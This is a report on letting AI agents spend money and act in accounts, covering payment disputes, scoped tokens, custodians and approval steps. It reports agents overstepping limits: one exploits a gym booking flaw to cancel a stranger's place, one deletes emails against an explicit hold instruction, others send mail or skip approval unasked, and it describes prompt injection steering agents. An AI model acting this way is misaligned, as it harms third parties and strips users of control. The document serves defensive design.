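The directive also has a rule that fits agents well, although it was written more with hotel and car hire bills in mind. A customer who authorised a payment through a merchant without fixing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge exceeds what she could reasonably have expected. Ana's usual €84 orders would help her show that €140 was unexpected. US law has no equally general rule for card purchases.

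### Wrong lenses, $140 and a fraudulent shop

| Outcome | US debit card | US credit card | EU payment, with the same figures in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong lenses for 84 | Probably authorised, so Ana depends on the shop's returns policy | The same, unless the shop sent something other than what the agent ordered | Authorised, but she can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days if the sealed box is unopened |
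| The agent spends 140 against a limit of 90 | Probably Ana's loss if she gave the agent the card | Probably Ana's loss, because the agent had apparent authority | Refundable if she approved a lower amount, and perhaps if she approved no exact amount |
| The agent pays 84 to a fraudulent shop that sends nothing | The first payment is open to argument, but later charges by the thief are unauthorised | She can dispute it as goods not delivered | Harder to recover if she authenticated the payment to that shop herself |

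The credit card clearly protects Ana better in the last row. Regulation Z treats undelivered goods as a billing error, so she has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it in writing with the card issuer. She doesn't have to prove that the agent lacked authority. Regulation E has no similar rule for goods. It does treat a transfer as unauthorised when a thief makes it with card details obtained by fraud, so it should cover the thief's next charge, even though the agent typed in the number.

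Prompt injection makes the first charge harder to classify. Ana can argue that the outsider who planted the text started the payment without her authority. Her bank can reply that her own agent made the payment using access she had given it. Both arguments are plausible under the current wording.

Card networks add private rules to these legal minimums. A bank can take a payment back from the shop through a chargeback. Visa groups disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived. A dispute over an agent ordering the wrong lens power from an honest shop doesn't fit any group well. If Ana reported the order as fraud, the shop could show that it came from her account and went to her home.

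Visa is set to handle chargebacks for purchases by OpenAI's agents, and it is changing the data it records with such mistakes in mind. A signed mandate could show whether Ana asked for the wrong lenses or the agent chose them. Visa would still need a rule for who pays when the agent was at fault. Charging the shop would make an honest seller pay for a mistake by another company's software and give shops another reason to block agents.

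## How can a permission be limited to one task and checked by the service?

The permission Ana granted in March still lets her agent buy from the lens shop even when she has asked it only to compare prices, because that instruction goes only to the company that runs the agent. To limit a permission to one task, someone has to pass the instruction to the shop in a form the shop's software can enforce.

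### An instruction the shop never receives

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of this gap. A person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. When the person disputes the charge, the shop has a record of an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

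Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, proposes five conditions for closing the gap. The table applies them to Ana's price comparison.

| Condition | In Ana's case | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A verifiable link between account, agent and task | The provider signs a record that Ana gave this agent this task at 13:55 | The shop has to trust the provider's account of what she wanted |
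| Limits specific to the task | "Compare prices, no purchase, until 14:30", in a form that software can check | The software may mistranslate her words, and she may not notice |
| A shared task reference | The same random reference appears in the records of the provider, the shop and the payment service | It connects the records but doesn't stop anything |
| A check before each action | At checkout, the shop compares the order with the limits and refuses it | The shop may not run the check |
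| Records that reveal later changes | Nobody can quietly rewrite what happened | An entry that was false from the start stays false |

Only the task's limits and the check at checkout would stop the purchase. The provider's signature gives the shop a reason to trust those limits. The task reference and the protected records would help Ana dispute the charge afterwards. AP2's signed mandates already do part of this for purchases, but Luitel points out that they don't determine who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

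### A permission for one order

When Ana does want the lenses, her permission could look like this:

```
task          c41f9e, a random reference
person        ana
agent         ana-agent, with its public key
service       the lens shop
actions       read one prescription, place one order
amount        at most $90, including shipping
expires       today, 14:30
delegation    none
sign-up       not allowed
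```

The shop should refuse anything that the permission doesn't list, such as a new delivery address. The permission's line on sign-ups is harder to enforce, because anyone can open the shop's registration page without a token. Unless the agent identifies itself there, the shop doesn't see the permission, and the line works only if the agent's own software enforces it.

Ana's permission also can't give the agent rights that she doesn't have. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a task's grant as part of the user's authority, with further limits from an organisation's policy. For the lens order, this gives four limits, and the agent may do only what all four allow:

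```
effective permission  =  Ana's rights  ∩  the agent's grant
                         ∩  the task's limits  ∩  the shop's rules
```

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap between sets. The next table tests the same $84 order under two different instructions.

| Limit | "Reorder my lenses for at most $90" | "Compare prices, but don't buy" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's rights | Allow it, because the account and prescription are hers | Allow it |
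| The agent's grant | Allows it, because the March token covers orders | Allows it |
| The task's limits | Allow it, because $84 is under $90 | Forbid any purchase |
| The shop's rules | Allow it, because the prescription is still valid | Allow it |
| Result | The shop accepts the order | The shop refuses the order |

The shop already has the information it needs to check Ana's rights, the grant and its own rules. Only the task's limits have to come from outside, so if they never arrive, the shop can't tell that anything is missing.

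The overlap also limits the permissions the agent can gain from a web page. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps the agent choose between actions a grant already allows from information that would expand the grant. A product page can help the agent work out which box contains Ana's usual lenses. If the page contains an instruction to deliver them to a new address, the agent needs her approval, however convincing the instruction is.

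### A stranger loses a place at the gym

An Australian man named Andrew used an OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. The agent found that it could reserve places much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Later, when he was fourth on a waiting list, Andrew asked whether there was a way to move up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person in first place, then told Andrew he was now third. It couldn't put the person back when he asked it to.

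IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that Andrew received the first place. The agent's message contradicts this, and removing one person ahead of him would have moved him only from fourth to third. The press accounts all draw on one ABC News report, which relied partly on what the agent told Andrew.

Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's place, so no instruction from him could have authorised his agent to do it. The gym's system allowed the cancellation because the website's limits didn't apply in the underlying software, according to IBTimes UK. A person using the website would probably never have noticed this. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

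In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and advised online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly (ASD, 2026). Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so the advice to services would have done more to prevent this incident.

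A lens shop could make the same mistake. Suppose another customer has ordered the last box of the lenses Ana uses, and her agent sends a cancellation with that customer's order number. The shop has to check both that her agent may cancel orders and that the order belongs to Ana. It must check this on its own servers for every request, because an agent can bypass any limit that exists only on the web page.

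*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common toolkits for building agents, found that the toolkits restrict which tools a model can use but don't, by default, authorise each call. A developer who gives an agent an ordering tool for an $84 purchase may therefore also have allowed an $840 one.

Checks of this kind can contain an attack even when it misleads the model. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replayed requests that models had made after exposure to an attack, using either broad or narrow credentials. With the broad credentials, 1,649 requests that went beyond the task succeeded. None did with the three narrow set-ups, as expected, because their credentials excluded those actions by design. The test covered only which actions and resources a credential allowed, so an order for the wrong lenses within Ana's limits would still go through.

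### Tokens that carry the limits

A delegation token names Ana as its subject and the agent as its actor. With the task's limits added, the token for her order might contain these fields:

```
sub                    ana
act                    ana-agent
aud                    the lens shop
exp                    14:30
cnf                    fingerprint of the agent's public key
authorization_details  type          lens_order
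                       max_orders    1
                       max_amount    9000  USD
```

The amount is in cents. The `aud` field names the intended recipient, so any other shop should reject the token. The last field comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets software request a detailed permission instead of a plain scope such as `orders.create`. The lens shop would have to define fields such as `max_amount` itself and write the code that checks them.

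South and colleagues propose dividing this information among three tokens. One identifies Ana and another describes the agent. Ana signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out the limits. Under Luitel's proposal, the agent's provider signs the record, so the shop depends on the provider to report Ana's wishes correctly. Ana's signature on the delegation token lets the shop check that she approved the limits, if it trusts the company that vouches for her identity.

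*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that detailed requests may not be enough, because if a request is as specific as "$100 to Bob", each call would need its own permission and the person would end up confirming every step. Ana's order mostly avoids this problem because one permission with a maximum amount lets the agent choose between an $84 cart and an $86 one. The objection is stronger when the agent learns an important detail only partway through the task, such as the amount due if Ana asked it to pay her optician's latest invoice.

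Software can also lose the limits when it turns an approved permission into a token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, while the system issues a general token for sending mail. If software reduced Ana's permission to `orders.create`, the shop could validate the token correctly and still accept a $140 order. Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this amounts to a simple rule:

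```
everything the token allows  ⊆  everything Ana approved
```

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A token that is too narrow may block useful work, but one that is too broad allows actions the user did not permit.

The `cnf` field protects the token against theft. With DPoP, the agent's software keeps a private key and signs a short proof for every request. The proof contains the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce a new proof without the key. But *Compromise Is Not Consequence* points out that DPoP isn't an authorisation policy. If a hostile page steers the agent, the agent's software will sign the harmful request with the correct key.

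Some of these methods are established, while others are still proposals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which has no formal standing.

| Method | Use in Ana's order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Exchanges one token for a narrower one that names Ana and the agent | IETF standard |
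| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Expresses the $90 limit | IETF standard, but each service defines its own fields |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties the token to the agent's key | IETF standard |
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | Lets Ana consent to a named agent | IETF draft as of October 2025 |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Preserves both identities when a task moves to another company | IETF draft as of October 2025 |
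| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Gives services a common way to record who acts for whom | IETF draft, April 2026 |
| Shared Signals Framework | Tells other services that Ana has withdrawn access | OpenID Foundation specification |
| Delegation token signed by the user | Proves that Ana herself approved the limits | Research proposal |

A shop could build most of Ana's token from published standards. But it couldn't expect every agent to be able to interpret the token, because companies haven't agreed on what an order permission should contain or how to describe the agent.

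### Sub-agents, retries and revocation

If Ana allowed delegation, her agent could ask a second agent to find her prescription, but should pass on only the right to read that prescription. One of the two ways South describes to narrow a permission like this is token exchange, in which the first agent asks the authorisation server for a more limited token. This keeps control with the server but takes an extra request each time.

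Token formats such as Macaroons let the holder add a restriction without contacting the server. The software computes a new signature from the old signature and the added restriction:

```
new signature  =  HMAC(old signature, "read prescription only")
```

HMAC is a keyed hash function, so the second agent, which receives only the new signature, can't recover the old one from it. The agent can therefore add further restrictions but can't remove this one.

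Narrow permissions can together allow more than the person authorised. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the task to two other agents, each also with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the person gets two items. In Ana's case, that would be two $84 orders. To prevent this, some system has to keep a shared count, then check it and reserve the single order for one agent in one indivisible step.

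Retries cause a similar problem. Services often recognise a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But after a timeout, an agent may order two small boxes instead of one large one. The identifier may no longer match, so the shop could treat the second attempt as a new order.

The effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the order has got. If the agent submits an order at 14:04 and Ana revokes the permission at 14:05, she blocks any retry but still has to cancel the order with the shop. If the connection failed at 14:04, it may be unclear whether the order went through, and Zhou and Zhang advise treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms either way.

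Tokens that an agent narrows offline are harder to revoke, because the server may have no record of them. The Shared Signals Framework lets companies tell one another almost immediately that access has ended, but only if they have all connected to it. If that message never arrives, Ana's token still expires at 14:30.

### Leaving the credential with a custodian

A custodian is software that holds Ana's credential and uses it for the agent. The agent requests an action, and the custodian carries it out only if her permission covers it. The custodian stays between the agent and the service for every request, unlike a password manager that fills in a login and then leaves the agent in an open session.

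*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the smallest set of OAuth scopes its task needs. It starts with no permissions granted. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates which scopes the plan needs, and the person approves any new ones. Ordinary code then checks each call before MiniScope forwards it with the person's real credentials.

Suppose the lens shop offers `prescription.read`, `orders.create` and `account.manage`, and `account.manage` covers twenty operations, including the two the agent needs. MiniScope rates a scope as more sensitive if it allows more operations, so it would choose the two narrow scopes. It uses integer programming, a standard method for optimising choices between whole items, to find the least sensitive combination of scopes that covers the operations needed.

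Zhu and colleagues tested the system on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The system added at most 7% to the running time. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70 to 83% optimality and open ones 20 to 34%. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but a model can be misled in a way that the solver can't. They also used the method to find six real connectors that had more access than they needed.

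MiniScope can't distinguish between actions that the same scope allows. If `orders.create` covers any amount, a $140 order passes. MiniScope also doesn't evaluate the agent's plan. If the agent proposes searching Ana's email for her lens power, MiniScope finds the smallest permission for reading email, even though the shop already has her prescription. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that a system should compare plans before it minimises permissions.

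Sometimes there is no single smallest permission. Suppose the agent can find the lens power in Ana's order history or in her prescription file. Each source is sufficient, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines such cases and notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. A solver will pick one source according to the weights its designers assigned, but Ana may care more about keeping that one private.

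Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed a custodian that can limit an approval to a single action. For Ana's order, it would work like this:

1. The agent prepares an ordinary order request, with a reference in place of the credential.
2. The custodian turns the request into a standard description, which includes the shop, the items, the $84 total, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses. It adds a random number that works only once.
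3. Ana's phone displays the description. She approves it with a passkey, which signs a hash of the description and the random number. The passkey also produces a key that unlocks the stored credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, the expiry time and the random number.
5. It unlocks the credential, places the order and returns only the result to the agent.

The passkey signs this value:

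```
H( label ‖ random number ‖ H(description) )
```

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label keeps the signature from being valid for any other purpose. If the agent changed the total to $140 after Ana approved $84, the description's hash would change and the signature check would fail. Someone who copied the custodian's disk would find only an encrypted credential, because the encryption key comes from Ana's passkey.

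Yu and colleagues set out seven security properties and prove that SUDP has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The four central properties are that every action must trace back to the user's approval, match the approved action and stay within the approved limits, and that an attacker who controls the agent must not obtain the credential. The proof also covers theft of the custodian's stored data and, if the service supports replacing credentials, damage from old ones. The remaining property, protection against someone who reads the custodian's memory during an action, requires special hardware.

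In a timing test, a call took 1.21 milliseconds through SUDP and 0.45 milliseconds without it. The test used a simulated passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and approve the request. Ana would need several seconds for that, so her review would account for nearly all the time SUDP adds.

The proof also assumes that the description contains everything that matters. If the shop's order form has a subscription field and the custodian leaves it out of the description, Ana could approve one order and receive lenses every month. SUDP lets a person approve unlimited uses until a set date, to avoid repeated requests. The credential stays hidden, but such a broad approval could recreate the problem with the March grant.

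Both custodians use the service's existing interface, so the lens shop wouldn't have to change anything if it already accepted orders from software. But Ana loses some protection, because the shop may still be unable to tell the agent from her, and the agent can avoid the custodian if it finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Browsers are harder to control because the custodian has to work out what a click will do. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system that intercepts a browser's requests and matches them to actions such as making a purchase. ceLLMate would need an accurate description of how the lens shop's site works.

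### Signatures that identify an agent

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets a website verify which company runs an agent. The company publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs parts of each request with the matching private key. The website uses the public key to check the signature, whatever network address the request came from. South calls this a passport for agents and reports that Cloudflare, Vercel and the browser company Browserbase are working on it. The signature format, HTTP Message Signatures, is already an IETF standard.

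This helps the lens shop tell a known company's agent from an anonymous bot. But the company may run agents for millions of people, and its signature doesn't prove that Ana sent this one.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. It lets a shop check whether Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send payment information and details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. An agent that Ana told only to compare prices could still send a correctly signed request to pay. The signature would prove that the request came from an approved agent, but the shop would also need to see what Ana had permitted to know that it should refuse.

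With both, the shop could also enforce the ban on sign-ups in her permission. It would recognise the agent on the registration page, ask to see its permission and turn it away. An agent that left out its signature would look like any other visitor, so this works only with companies that choose to identify their agents.

### Tasks that are hard to state in advance

Few people would write a permission like Ana's by hand. South and colleagues suggest that she describe the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and review the result. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as accounts and files, because software can list these more reliably than every step of an open-ended task.

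The translation may still be wrong, and a hostile page could influence it, as the dishonest shop influenced the camera mandate in the AP2 test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about PAuth, the system that *Beyond OAuth* proposes. PAuth derives permissions from parts of a task written in plain language. Those parts can be ambiguous, and an attacker may get the system to request a broader permission than the person intended.

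Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, which would suit the lens order. Ana could first let the agent read her prescription and look at prices and stock. The agent would then propose a specific order, and she would approve a second permission for that order alone. If her usual box were out of stock, she would find out before anyone wrote a rule allowing its purchase. However, this would interrupt her one more time than granting a single permission at the start.

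Narrow permissions can also stop an agent from doing useful work. In a second experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, on the AgentDojo benchmark, agents completed few of their tasks. *Authorization Architectures* therefore argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Counting blocked attacks isn't enough, because a system that refused every request would block them all. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60% depending on the type of user, so users at the upper end would have to answer a lot of questions.

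However, much of today's access is broader than the work requires. *OAuthHub* (2026) analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace. Slack's add-on for Google Drive requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a person's files, although it only needs to create files or change how they are shared. The education platform Canvas requests full access to Drive but only reads files when a student selects one to submit. Developers could remove permissions like these without making the apps less useful.

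### Why a shop would take part

South and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends partly on the services that enforce it. The lens shop would have to define its permissions, check them on every request and keep the records. It would have better evidence in disputes and perhaps fewer returns, but a small shop may not think that worth the cost, and a shop that wants to keep agents out has even less reason to take part.

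South describes a gateway that checks the detailed token at the entrance to a service, then passes the request on with the simple API key that an older system uses. The lens shop could buy such a gateway instead of rebuilding its ordering software. The gateway would still have to check each order against the $90 limit, because a simple key can't carry that limit to the ordering software.

Legislation could also push services to take part. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which defines a "custodial user agent" as one that acts for a person in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. The bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a person delegated authority to an agent. Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. NIST plans to start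 with agents inside organisations and leave consumer agents like Ana's for later.

### The privacy cost of identification

If a company such as Google vouches for Ana each time her agent visits a service, the company can learn that she uses a lens shop, a pharmacy and a therapist's booking site. South and colleagues recommend giving each service a different identifier for her so that the services can't compare records, but Google would still see all three visits.

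Luitel's task reference poses a smaller version of the same risk. It contains no name or account number, but any company that sees it can link the records of that task. He suggests making it short-lived and showing it only to the companies that take part.

Ana could get more privacy from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that she keeps in a digital wallet. She could show the lens shop only the claims it needs, and the shop could check the issuer's signature without telling the issuer where she was shopping. South and colleagues note that these credentials take extra work to match OpenID Connect's well-tested support for revocation. If the shop never contacts the issuer, it may not find out that Ana has withdrawn her permission, so the credential needs to expire soon after it is issued.

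## When must an agent stop and ask?

A user can type "Ask me before you order anything" into the chat, but the model then has to apply that instruction at the right moment. Alternatively, the software that runs the agent can hold every order until the user taps a button to approve it. The typed instruction fails if the model overlooks it, misreads it or treats it as irrelevant. The approval step still works in those cases, provided the software detects that the agent is placing an order.

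### Two agents that didn't ask

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an OpenClaw agent to sort her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she had it work on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her first post gave the instruction as "confirm before acting", according to Fortune (2026).

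The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

She blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces older text with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she says her instruction was lost in the process. That is plausible, but another possible cause is a "be proactive" line left in the agent's instruction files. She had deleted every one she could find but thought she might have missed one.

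Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then act. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but it works only if the model follows it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer, because the agent could still have suggested deletions but couldn't have carried them out.

The other incident involved Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant. In August, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that it had sent an email from her account without asking her first, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. The message was harmless, but she disconnected her email. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, citing TechCrunch, reports that she had expected the assistant to check with her before sending. Neither source mentions her telling it to check.

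Yue's agent therefore acted against an explicit instruction, while Instinct may not have broken any. A built-in approval step for outgoing email would have covered Stanton even though she hadn't thought to ask for one. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

### How software can enforce the question

For Ana's order, an enforced approval step would work like this:

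1. The model requests an action, such as submitting the $84 cart.
2. Software outside the model intercepts the request and checks whether it needs approval.
3. If so, the software holds the request and shows it to Ana.
4. Her answer goes straight to that software, so the model can't answer for her.
5. The software carries out the request exactly as she saw it, or discards it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions. Twelve enforce those permissions with ordinary code or by asking the user. Others use a second model to decide, which can also make mistakes or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

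Step 2 is difficult because the software has to identify what each action does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a filter that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories, such as spending and deleting, based on their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a rule that banned a whole category, the filter missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Like the toolkits in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the filter checks tools rather than individual calls.

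A refusal can also be too narrow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary. If Ana refuses to let the agent log in at a rival shop, software that blocks only that login won't stop the agent from ordering there as a guest.

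### What dots may do

OpenAI's rules for dots combine fixed limits, approvals and settings that the user can change.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read permitted sources and save private notes without an assignment | Allowed |
| Send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser during that background research | Blocked |
| Fill in a saved login | Needs approval |
| Buy something with ChatGPT Wallet | Needs approval for every purchase |
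| Act through a connected app | Depends on the app's permission setting and the risk of the action |
| Change a password | The person must take over |

Users can write custom rules that make an OpenAI dot stricter or more flexible, but those rules can't lift the limits on background research, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. It also reports that dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT and Codex. A permission that a user loosened for an ordinary chat may therefore also apply to their dot.

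OpenAI offers two settings between asking about everything and allowing everything. One lets ChatGPT read without asking, and the other also lets it take low-risk actions. Actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo may need more review. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, changing security settings and making a purchase. For some sensitive actions, ChatGPT may refuse instead of asking.

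OpenAI also says that safety checks help dots follow instructions such as to draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. Its December announcement doesn't explain whether ordinary code or another model runs these checks, so it is unclear how well they would work if the dot lost track of the instruction, as Yue's agent apparently did.

Tom's Guide points out that a dot can make approved purchases with cards saved at merchants as well as through the wallet, so it could use the card Ana has saved at the lens shop. It recommends one spending rule for every payment method and a reminder that a budget isn't permission to buy. For example, "Reorder my lenses for at most $90" gives permission and sets a limit, while "I have $90 for lenses" only sets a limit.

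OpenAI's Model Spec, which underlies these product rules, describes how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the latest revision models should check when they expect a person might not endorse a request on reflection. The revision also moves the principle of controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. Both are aims for training, and a model can fall short of them.

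### Claude's "Needs approval" setting

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, each permission had three settings: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log showed the request marked `approvalRequired: false`. Claude's explanation, that it had inferred permission from the prompt, is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession". The user could stop Claude from skipping approval only by blocking the tool.

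A draft does little harm, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects to be the one who approves. Anthropic may have changed the feature since. OpenAI's coding agent Codex handled this better by making review by a model a visible option that was off by default.

In a normal chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, but the researchers found no way to set permissions in agent mode, which used a remote browser. In that mode, the agent opened Gmail freely. Dots also work through both plugins and a browser, so an approval rule for one route needs a matching rule for the other.

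### How people answer approval requests

Yan tested how people use these controls. The 113 participants, US residents who didn't work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

One group of participants approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

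| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unneeded actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection, mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. In the group that set rules, 148 unneeded actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them. People in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

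The difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rules group and the model-review group didn't. Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the randomised participants alone showed a similar gap.

Asking people to approve or reject each action didn't work especially well either. People in that group approved an average of 2.8 of the 7 unneeded actions. Some approvals may reflect what they wanted. Thirty of the 34 agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let the agent read private messages it didn't need, which is harder to explain.

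The participants weren't spending their own money, and the study took about eleven minutes, which is too short to measure fatigue. Evidence of fatigue comes from people who use agents at work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

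These reports describe cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval requests prevent problems. They do suggest that adding prompts can lead to less review once people start switching the prompts off.

### Approve each action or set a limit?

Yan proposes that software could learn from repeated approvals. If a person keeps approving messages to one recipient, the agent could suggest a rule that allows them. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue or pressure to finish. An agent that treated those approvals as a preference would be basing a standing permission on inattention. Yan's version reduces this risk by asking the person to confirm the new rule, but a tired person may approve that too.

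A limit works better if it settles in advance whether the agent may act. In Yan's study, both actions that read private data were unnecessary, so a "never" rule for reading private data would have blocked them without affecting the task. If all 35 people in the rules group had chosen that rule and otherwise behaved the same way, the share of unneeded actions blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%. But "never spend money" would have stopped a ride that the task required, a problem people couldn't solve with four broad categories.

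It is much easier for Ana to decide in advance to permit one order of her usual lenses from this shop for at most $90. If software enforces those conditions, the agent doesn't need to ask again about an $84 cart that meets them. It should ask if the shop offers a different brand or adds a subscription. It is still worth showing Ana the cart the first time, in case the agent has picked the wrong lenses. Once an order has arrived correctly, asking her to approve an identical one adds little.

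Individual approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, varied or hard to undo. Ana opens few accounts and seldom sends anyone a health record, so asking her each time needn't wear her out. A general rule would also be hard to write, because the right answer depends on who receives the information and why.

### A graded scheme for Ana's agent

Companies already grade actions roughly. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an earlier browser agent, describes confirmation before transactions, a "Watch Mode" for email and other high-risk sites, and refusal of the riskiest tasks. The scheme below combines such practices with lessons from the failures described above, and it has not been tested as a whole. It rates each action on reversibility, cost, data exposure and effect on identity, and the most serious of the four ratings determines which rule applies.

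| Action | Can Ana undo it? | Cost | Data exposed | Effect on identity | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one past order | Nothing to undo, but the agent may remember it | None | Little | None | Go ahead and keep a record |
| Sign in to the lens shop | Yes, by signing out | None directly | The whole account | The agent can act as Ana | Ask once per task |
| Pay $84 within a $90 limit | Usually, by cancelling or returning | Bounded | Little that is new | None | Go ahead if software enforces the limit, otherwise ask |
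| Open an account | Only partly | Often none | A new copy of her details | Creates a new account and accepts terms in her name | Ask every time |
| Change a recovery address | Perhaps not, if she loses access | None directly | Potentially the whole account | Can transfer control of the account | Ana does it herself |
| Share a health record | No | None directly | Highly sensitive | Links her to a diagnosis or treatment | Ask every time, for a named document and recipient |

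Price is a poor guide to when an agent must stop and ask, because the last three actions may cost nothing yet can do more lasting harm than an unwanted box of lenses.

Reading is at the bottom only because the agent reads a single order. A request to search the user's whole mailbox would rate much higher, since the agent may keep what it finds. Al Bayan reports that Claire Vo said she disconnected her Google account from Instinct at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. The assistant told her it had kept earlier messages so that it could search them. Under Instinct's November privacy policy, the company stops using and keeping data that came directly from Google Workspace when a user disconnects it, unless the law requires otherwise. The company may keep data from other services until the user asks it to delete that data.

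The lens prescription is also a health record. If the shop already has it, reordering shares nothing new. The agent should ask the user before sending it to another shop, and should send only the prescription, not the whole file that contains it.

Changing a recovery address needs the strictest rule because it can give someone else control of the account. The agent could open the settings page and explain what to enter, but the user should type the address and complete any identity check. The software must apply the same rule to other ways of gaining control of the account, such as an emailed reset link.

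### What a useful request shows

An approval request should describe the effect of an action in terms that Ana can check. For her order, it might look like this:

```
PLACE THIS ORDER?

Service       The lens shop, with its verified web address
Account       Ana's existing account
Action        Order 2 boxes of her usual monthly lenses
Amount        $84 in total, including shipping and tax
              No repeat charges
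Data shared   Nothing new. The shop has her prescription
To undo       Cancel within 1 hour, or return unopened
Permission    This order only

[Order once]   [Change something]   [Don't order]
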